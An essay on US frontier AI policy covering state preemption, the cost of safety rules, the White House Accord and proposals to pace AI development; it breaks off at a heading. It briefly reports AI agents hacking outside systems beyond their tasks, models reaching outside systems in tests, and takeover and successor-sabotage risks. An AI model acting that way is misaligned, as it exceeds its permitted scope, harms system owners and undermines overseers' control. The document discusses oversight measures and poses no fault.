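Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so holding back regulation has mostly meant stopping states from regulating it. After the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt also failed, and in December Trump issued an executive order to challenge state laws in court. A January 2026 Justice Department memo set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that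 conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. One of its grounds is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on the company's request to block it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In August the department backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of people, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A judge refused to suspend the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according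 to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling leaves open how far states may regulate AI.

Neither law has much to do with how fast companies develop frontier models. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes assistant attorney general Harmeet Dhillon, who objected that such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology". Whether or not that objection is sound, it doesn't depend on competition with China.

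In Congress, supporters of preemption (a federal override of state law) have had to offer more in return. In June the White House proposed federal laws on children's online safety, AI imitations of real people and age checks in exchange for preemption (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The same month Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft House bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). One safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

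By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go much further. Their draft would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This kind of preemption would increase regulation of frontier companies, and accelerationists who have asked only for a single national standard would have trouble objecting to it.

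Six months after the December order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were still legislating. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take over in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

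The administration has also regulated frontier models itself, case by case. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* reports that the June order against Anthropic's models baffled many experts. A watchdog group has since sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. American Global Strategies warns that companies stop investing when they have to keep rebuilding their compliance systems. Unpublished rules and sudden orders seem at least as likely as a written law to cause that.

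### Whether fewer rules mean faster development

The case for acceleration assumes that fewer rules speed up development, that faster development produces a larger lead, and that a larger lead makes the country safer. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) examines a similar argument. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could. He thinks this belief makes three false promises: that the lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that racing brings security.

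His evidence on innovation comes largely from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorise them by 40 percent. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. He also argues that California helped create Tesla by requiring carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles.

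An accelerationist has good answers to these examples. The first two show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, not that it is faster than no regulation. A review of 9.9 months would use up most of a one-year lead in AI. California's rule did spur innovation, but in the direction the state wanted. A safety rule for AI might likewise improve safety research without making models more capable any sooner.

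Abiri also cites a survey about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI, in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help the market grow. He concedes that bad rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. His evidence supports the claim that a rule's design matters a great deal. Measurements of the effects of AI safety rules would be much better evidence of whether they slow AI down than examples from cars or medicines.

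But accelerationists have not shown that safety rules are what holds American AI back. Most of the obstacles that American Global Strategies lists are unrelated to safety rules, such as slow permits, scarce electricity, restrictive immigration rules and the national debt. Congress could address all of these without dropping any safety tests. A compulsory test also adds little time if the company would have run it anyway, and the leading companies promised internal and external review in the September accord. If they keep that promise, repealing a law that required the same review would spare them little more than paperwork.

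The firm also says that Chinese industries are "very lightly regulated", which is misleading for AI. Abiri points out that since 2023 Beijing has required security assessments before companies release generative AI to the public, and regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. Most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks. Beijing also removed a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules, apparently to help Chinese developers. The rules focus heavily on political content, so they are weak evidence that China is managing the dangers of frontier AI. But they show that a country can delay its own companies and remain a close rival.

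### Whether speed produces a lasting lead

A rule's effect on the lead depends on what it delays. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and requires a month of testing before each release. If developers work on the next model during the test, the lead in released models falls to 11 months and stays there, however many models follow. A rule that slowed research by 5 percent would shrink the lead by only about 0.6 months a year, but after 20 months the loss would equal that from testing, and it would keep growing. Recursive self-improvement could make it grow faster. An opponent of regulation therefore has more reason to worry about rules that slow research than about tests before release.

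Abiri doubts that any lead in AI lasts long. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over about a year. The gaps narrowed even though American companies had far more compute and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion for Chinese ones.

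He attributes this partly to falling costs. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Followers also benefit when researchers change jobs and when companies publish their models or the models leak.

His figures stop in February 2025, and the American lead did not disappear after that. Test scores also converge when both models approach full marks, even if one is much better at harder work. His point about copying is sound, but his figures overstate the convergence.

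Accelerationists can accept that each advance spreads quickly and argue that this is why America has to keep making new ones. If China needs a year to copy an American model, it would catch up a year after America stopped improving its models. American Global Strategies calls the race "a marathon, not a sprint", and its argument does not depend on any single lead being permanent.

This answers Abiri, but it makes the race less urgent. In a long race, a month spent testing a dangerous model would rarely decide the outcome. Recursive self-improvement would make the race urgent again, but it would also make testing more important.

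### Whether winning makes AI safer

The third promise is security, which the other two are supposed to serve. Following Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, Abiri divides the dangers by how soon they might arrive. Disinformation and cyberattacks come first, then biological weapons, then AI that nobody can control. Many of the defences he discusses depend on law. These include labels that record where an image came from, checks by laboratories on who orders dangerous DNA, and tests of models before release. He argues that a government that gives up these defences for speed will soon face adversaries with the same AI and have fewer ways to protect itself.

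American rules bind American companies, while a terrorist can download a Chinese model. This is a serious objection to relying on model tests alone, but not to DNA checks, which would help whichever model the terrorist had used. Those checks also barely slow AI development, so competition with China is no reason to oppose them.

Trump has suggested that winning the AI race would help with the risks of AI. The Action Plan expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set AI standards, so winning might help by spreading American safety standards along with American AI. But the United States would first need safety standards worth spreading, and holding back regulation makes those less likely. Companies might develop good standards voluntarily, but pressure to release first gives them a reason to keep those standards modest.

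Another version of the argument is that democracies should build AGI first so that it reflects their values. Abiri replies that authoritarian governments could simply copy or steal the result and remove its safeguards. He wrongly cites Llama 3 as a model whose weights leaked within days. The article he cites is about a 2023 leak of an earlier Llama model, and Meta published Llama 3's weights itself. His general worry is still reasonable, because theft and distillation do happen. A government that wanted to be sure of better security would probably have to require it.

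Alignment researchers may also need the most advanced models to learn how those models fail. Abiri answers that researchers with full access to frontier models still cannot reliably stop them from deceiving people. That is true, but it doesn't show that researchers would do as well without access. His better argument comes from the history of genetic engineering. In 1975, biologists who had paused some experiments met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume them, with stricter precautions for more dangerous work. AI companies could similarly build a model and let researchers study it before releasing it, so the need for access doesn't justify skipping the tests.

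The last argument is that safety discoveries spread freely while a lead in capability compounds, so a country that slowed down to do safety research would be giving that research to a competitor that had kept racing. Abiri cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a case where early regulation was beneficial, but that treaty binds many countries, so it is poor evidence about what happens when one country acts alone. He could have used his own evidence that capabilities spread quickly too. If they do, the racing country also gives away much of what it gains. This weakens the argument without refuting it, since the country that slows down could still fall some way behind.

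### Selling chips to the other side

Some officials who oppose safety rules because of China have also supported selling China advanced chips. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's order on AI safety. Sacks thought the order had "hamstrung" American companies, and that Biden had issued it without asking whether China would do the same. Yet in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese companies, though he said in September 2026 that he wanted to keep America's lead.

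They want China to stay dependent on American technology. If Chinese programmers write their software for Nvidia's chips, switching to Huawei's will be costly. Nvidia earns money to spend on better chips, Huawei loses customers who would help it improve, and Washington can still threaten to cut off supply. American Global Strategies expects that whoever ends up with the largest AI ecosystem will have "a significant presence in the Chinese market".

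Critics answer that who has the compute matters most. A Chinese company that buys an American chip can train models on it for years, even if later deliveries stop. Beijing wants its own chip industry in any case, and it can use American chips to fill the gap while Huawei catches up.

Beijing's decision to keep out most of the H200s supports the critics' argument about dependence, since a government that felt unable to manage without American chips would have let them in. But it also weakens their warning about compute, because most of the chips are not reaching China.

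Opposing safety rules while selling chips to China makes sense if the goal is market share, but not if coming second would threaten the nation's survival. By the rough formula used above for chips, unlimited H200 sales could have shortened America's lead by four months or more if they had continued long enough. An official who accepted that risk cannot easily argue that competition with China makes a month of safety testing too dangerous.

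American Global Strategies faces the same difficulty. It warns that AI will make Chinese missiles more accurate and Chinese drones more dangerous, but it also wants fewer controls on the general-purpose chips and models that could help China build them. It proposes restricting only what would "meaningfully threaten" American security. That is hard to do because, as the firm itself says, AI can be embedded in every sector, and China's policy of sharing commercial AI with its army makes it harder. Bessent avoids this problem because he wants to restrict chip sales as well as win the race, but his position depends on controls that many accelerationists expect to fail.

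## Safety rules that cost little speed

Premise 3, that domestic safety rules slow AI development enough to matter, may be true of some rules and not others. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, makes a similar point about the claim that America should not regulate AI until China does. The Clean Air Act prevents harm in America whatever China does, so nobody says America should do without it until China passes a similar law. Some harms from AI would cross borders, as greenhouse gases do, and an American rule would prevent only part of them, but it could still be worth having if it imposed little burden.

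### How a rule takes up time

Disclosure rules take up the time of the people who write the documents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mostly disclosure rules. They require the largest developers to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks, which the leading companies were already doing voluntarily, according to the AI governance essay *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026). By August 2026 Illinois had also passed a disclosure law (*Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*, 2026).

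Private reports to the government can contain details that would be unsafe to publish, and they need not take much longer to prepare. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to regularly report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

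Whistleblower rules slow companies down even less, since they mainly forbid them to punish employees for reporting dangers. SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law to protect anyone at an AI company who reports a serious and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. They accept that such a law might lead to some frivolous lawsuits, and that a badly drafted one could help employees steal trade secrets.

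Tests and audits need skilled people, some compute and access for outsiders. They delay a model only if the company has to wait for the results. An approval rule always makes the company wait, however much it spends, because it cannot release the model until a regulator agrees. A limit on development itself, such as a cap on the size of training runs, slows research, so the delay grows for as long as the limit lasts.

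### The price of the lightest rules

In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of disclosure, testing and audits in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He allowed $25 million for testing whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and chose a higher figure for a company because it would pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

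People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that the real burden would be staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he thought safety advocates would ask for next.

If training costs 2 percent more, a company with a fixed budget can afford 1/1.02 as much of it. Alexander put the American lead in compute at ten to one, so the rules would reduce it to 10/1.02, or about 9.8. He also assumed that a tenfold lead in compute was worth one to two years. A lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so the time lost is

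log₁₀(1.02) × (1 to 2 years) = 0.0086 × (365 to 730 days) ≈ 3 to 6 days.

This figure does not depend on the starting ratio. Other estimates put the American lead in compute at between 5:1 and 9:1, but as long as each tenfold increase is worth one to two years, the rules still set the United States back by three to six days.

The table extends the calculation to heavier rules. The first four rows use Alexander's method, and the last three count the delay directly.

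| Rule | Time lost | Share of a lead of one to two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure, whistleblower protection and company testing (adds 1% to training costs) | 2 to 3 days | 0.4% |
| The same, plus outside audits and chip location checks (2%) | 3 to 6 days | 0.9% |
| Rules that add 10% | 15 to 30 days | 4% |
| Ten sets of rules that each add 10% (training costs double) | 4 to 7 months | 30% |
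| Review for 30 days before release | 30 days | 4 to 8% |
| Approval that takes six months | 6 months | 25 to 50% |
| A limit that slows research by a fifth | 2.4 months for each year it lasts | 10 to 20% after one year |

Alexander acknowledges that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such burdens might accumulate, which he agrees could decide a close race. But he thinks anyone worried about losses of that size should worry far more about chip sales, which could cut the American lead in compute to about two to one.

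### Where the estimate fails

Alexander's method converts every burden of regulation into money, which works for salaries and compute but not for delay, because a company cannot buy back time spent waiting for a regulator. On his assumptions, a six-month approval delay would use up a quarter to half of the American lead. If the lead is six to 18 months, as Sheehan estimates, the delay would use up between a third and all of it. The loss would not necessarily grow with every release, but it would still be large enough to make premise 3 true.

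The estimate includes the time spent finding a danger but not the time spent fixing it. If a test shows that a model can help people make a biological weapon, the developer may need months to fix it. Suppose one model in ten fails and each failure takes three months to correct. The average delay is then about nine days per model, longer than the delay from tests and audits combined. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cause little delay partly because they let the company decide what to do about a danger. Some of the rules that cause the least delay may therefore also have the least effect. These two laws can still help, since a company that has to tell the government about a danger may find it harder to ignore.

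Alexander's 1 percent estimate is a round figure based on conversations with people in the industry, and nobody seems to have measured the actual share since the laws passed. The share is also higher for smaller companies. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 2.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run.

There is a case for exempting small developers, but the exemption is hard to write well. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for R1. Winter and Bullock therefore want a regulator to set and update the threshold, since changing a law can take many months. They concede that this gives more power to unelected officials.

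Rules for the users of AI may set America back more than rules for its developers. Alexander's example is Colorado's law against discrimination by AI, which he says requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess its effects every year. Such duties fall on thousands of organisations, and some might decide not to use AI at all. He expects China to compete mainly through applications such as robots and automated factories, so slow adoption could hurt America more than a small increase in training costs.

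### Rules that might protect a lead

Some safety rules could lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and Alexander called it the strictest AI cybersecurity law in force. Such protection could keep a dangerous model from escaping and Chinese spies from stealing it. If a stolen model would wipe out the whole lead, a measure that uses up 0.9 percent of the lead saves more than it uses, on average, if it makes theft just one percentage point less likely. But requiring developers to describe their security is weaker than requiring them to have it. Winter and Bullock would have the government write detailed security standards and make compliance a condition of federal contracts, so companies could decline but would lose government business.

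Devices that report the location of chips could also help with both safety and competition. Governments would need these or similar tools to monitor an international pause, and in the meantime the devices would make chip smuggling harder.

Light rules might also prevent heavier ones later. Alexander thinks that even a small AI disaster could cause a panic like the one that transformed aviation after 11 September 2001. If a panic stopped American AI development for six months, rules that delayed development by three to six days would save time on average as long as they made such a panic two to three percentage points less likely. That is a modest requirement, but nobody knows whether disclosure alone would meet it.

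The argument that safety rules build public trust is harder to assess. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had complained about state regulations a year earlier, said that month that "safety is how trust is earned." People who trust AI may well be more willing to use it. But much of the local opposition to data centres is about electricity and utility bills, which testing models would not change.

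A rule that slows American companies may slow Chinese ones too. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises an argument that China's progress depends closely on America's. If Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models, delaying those models leaves them less to copy, so America's lead shrinks by less than the length of the delay. The effect is limited to the part of China's progress that comes from copying.

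### China's own rules

China is an example of a country that regulates its AI developers while competing in AI. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objects that Amodei's plan treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that America and its allies have yet to build, even though China already has extensive rules. Chinese developers must register their models and have them assessed before offering them to the public, and they follow technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. They had reportedly registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

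Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world and finds that they "didn't dramatically slow down innovation". China is still a close rival under these rules, though nobody can say how fast its companies would have moved without them, especially since the companies were also short of chips.

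The Chinese assessments don't show that testing for catastrophic risks is equally quick. Beijing designed its early rules to control what AI said and spread online, but a model that avoids forbidden political content may still be able to discover new pathogens and evade human control. Beijing has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and has begun to set safeguards for AI agents, which act on their own. Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier model safety is newer in China than in the United States, and he thinks the two countries could usefully share ways of testing for these dangerous abilities.

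The rules also apply mainly when a company offers a model to the public, so a company could comply and still develop dangerous models internally as fast as it liked.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think both of America's instinctive responses to China, denying it technology and racing it, are mistaken. In their view, denial may have backfired, and Beijing does not seem to be rushing to build AGI. China's domestic rules fit the second claim, since a government that put speed above everything else would be unlikely to have delayed its own companies' chatbots, as these rules did.

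The case against racing is stronger than the case against export controls, which do limit how much AI China can run. Beijing might put political control above speed without caring any more than Washington does about losing control of AI. But America doesn't need China to share its safety concerns to adopt a rule that delays AI development by a few days.

### Powers between inaction and shutdown

American policy in 2026 has swung between asking companies for help and shutting their models down. In May, Trump called off the signing of an AI order. In June, he issued one that created a voluntary 30-day review, in which companies could give national security agencies early access to the models best at hacking. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Less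 than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which took them offline for everyone.

In August, officials and the leading companies met at the White House to end the confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the result, another voluntary framework. The White House decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), and smaller companies were unhappy about the secrecy. A 30-day review causes little delay, but companies can't prepare for it without seeing the criteria.

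Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for judging a security risk and choosing a proportionate remedy. The two Anthropic models were unavailable for 18 days, three to six times the delay implied by Alexander's 2 percent, although this affected one company and not American AI as a whole. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models and has emergency powers designed for AI. A power to restrict one dangerous function, for example, might have dealt with the problem without withdrawing both models. He also wants the agency to have enough money and staff, and to work towards getting allies to accept one another's reviews.

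The usual objection is that companies would capture such an agency or politicians would misuse it. Rasser answers that both are easier without one. The June order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. It is still unclear whether anyone independent checked the claim. Rasser's argument is a good reply to people who prefer the present arrangements, but an agency with clear legal powers could do more damage than an improvised order if it were captured or misused.

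Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which a government avoids heavy rules for now but builds up the information, staff and legal powers it would need to act well later. They assume that AI may transform society within ten years, and that how it would do so is very uncertain. They argue that a government that waits for the danger to become obvious will act too late, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and that detailed rules written now will probably rest on wrong guesses.

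Winter and Bullock would accept almost any cost to the taxpayer but very little slowing of innovation. They think that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, the 5 percent chance of it proving useful would justify the money many times over. The government could use the money to pay AI experts more, expand its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and organise a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. They also suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when something specified happens, such as a model showing a dangerous ability, and barely slow development until then.

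Critics might worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, particularly the danger that a government might use its powers over AI to entrench itself, so they leave out wider emergency powers. Most of their proposals would help officials understand AI without giving them more control over it.

A bigger difficulty is that preparation reduces danger only if the government acts in time, and recursive self-improvement could leave it very little time. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Since they published their essay in April 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reached outside systems during tests, so the time for preparation alone is arguably ending.

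In July Hassabis proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Bessent's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

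The article welcomes the idea but warns that a regulator funded by the companies could become too lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when clients paid for their own ratings. It adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate soon goes out of date if the model keeps changing. Thirty days is a short delay to accept for a test that finds real dangers, but a test that misses them would delay companies just as long.

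### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main answer so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

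1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the reports.

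None of this is compulsory. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, examined the pact's wording for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, so a company that didn't adopt them would not be breaking a promise. They say they "will" do only one thing, which is meet regularly to set standards. Martin found the text less detailed than the voluntary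 commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023. He also thought it left the companies' commercial incentives unchanged, since spending on safety makes business sense only if it earns as much as spending on capability.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, also objects that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they will have, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The best argument for the outside auditor and the board committee is that an internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it.

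The accord has become somewhat more specific since. In October the administration's new AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the six companies agreed to dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

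The accord still weakens premise 3. Six companies that compete with China and with each other have agreed in principle to outside audits, on a timetable of weeks, and the president who warns most often about losing the race signed the accord with them. A law requiring the same audits would also bind a company that later changed its mind.

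## Slowing at home while keeping a lead

Some people want to slow American AI development on purpose, so premise 3, that safety rules at home slow development enough to matter, is true of their proposals. They reply that a leading country can give up part of its lead for safety. If the United States is eight months ahead of China and gives up three, it is still five months ahead.

### The letter from AI company employees

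In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

A week later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of domestic proposals. The proposals treat American rules as a possible first step towards an international agreement, because the US can regulate its own companies without waiting for China. The group had spent about a week on the ideas and called them tentative.

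Few others had tried to be specific. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what pacing would involve, so opponents could attack measures that supporters did not want, and supporters could promise benefits that might never arrive. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, and thinks they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one.

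### Four ways to slow American companies

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's four mechanisms is a temporary halt to improving models. Companies would have to spend all their compute on inference (running finished models for customers) and none on training. The group thinks the US government could order this with little preparation, but only as a stopgap. Some progress would continue, because companies could generate training data in advance and keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

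A compute quota would let training resume slowly. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They would still earn money from their existing models. Auditors with extensive access would check the figures, and the government would regularly measure the capabilities of the newest models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the quotas.

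Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results of their safety quota and most of the code. A company that used the quota to improve its models would then be funding research that its competitors got for free. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would start with a safety quota of about 5 percent, low enough that it would not matter much if companies misused all of it.

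Larsen and Dean (2026) developed this idea for the same group in November, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log and classify every job that runs on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on making models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

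The government could also restrict which models companies use for research. Under the August proposal, a company could automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would barely slow a company whose new models are only slightly better than its old ones, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have little reason to object. The rule would slow a company a great deal if each model were far better than the last, which is when slowing down matters most. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the training of its successor.

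The fourth mechanism is a limit on risk. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work will cause an existential catastrophe in the coming months, and the company would have to keep the average estimate below a set level. It could do this by slowing down, using a safer design, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

In the group's example, a full-speed advance from AI that can do all coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that regulation could lower this to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead. With three companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month, because 54 company-months at 1 percent each give a total risk of 42 percent. But slowing down adds months, and if the same advance took 30 months, each company's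 monthly limit would have to be just under 0.6 percent to keep the total at 40 percent.

In August the AI Futures Project called this limit its best guess at the ideal system. On 30 November its blog published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which argues against starting with something similar. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval. A rule that only blocks dangerous models also would not stop spies from stealing research methods, and it may slow development too late. Westover would start with blunter rules, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

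The group also disagrees about when to begin. Its members agree that companies should slow sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think a sharp slowdown now would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All want to try a moderate slowdown immediately, so that officials and companies learn how to do it.

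### What Amodei proposed

In June 2026 Amodei asked for compulsory tests, not a slower pace. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the tests to cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and AI that automates research.

By September Amodei wanted a slowdown too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was as badly aligned could take over the entire internet.

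He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are different, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
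2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. By November, METR had reported that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

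On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses a new frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block a release, internal use or a training run.
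- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier company to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency stops companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei wants it to prevent the extreme case in which each model builds the next without people understanding or intervening. He would still let AI companies use their models for routine research chores, as they have for years. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

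In September, Amodei considered limiting research compute as a general way to pace AI development, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. The AI Futures Project disagrees, for much the same reasons as Westover. An auditor can more easily count the chips a company uses for research than judge whether its safety measures are good enough. But a compute cap slows careful and careless companies equally, and it becomes less effective if researchers learn to do more with less compute.

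### What Anthropic is doing itself

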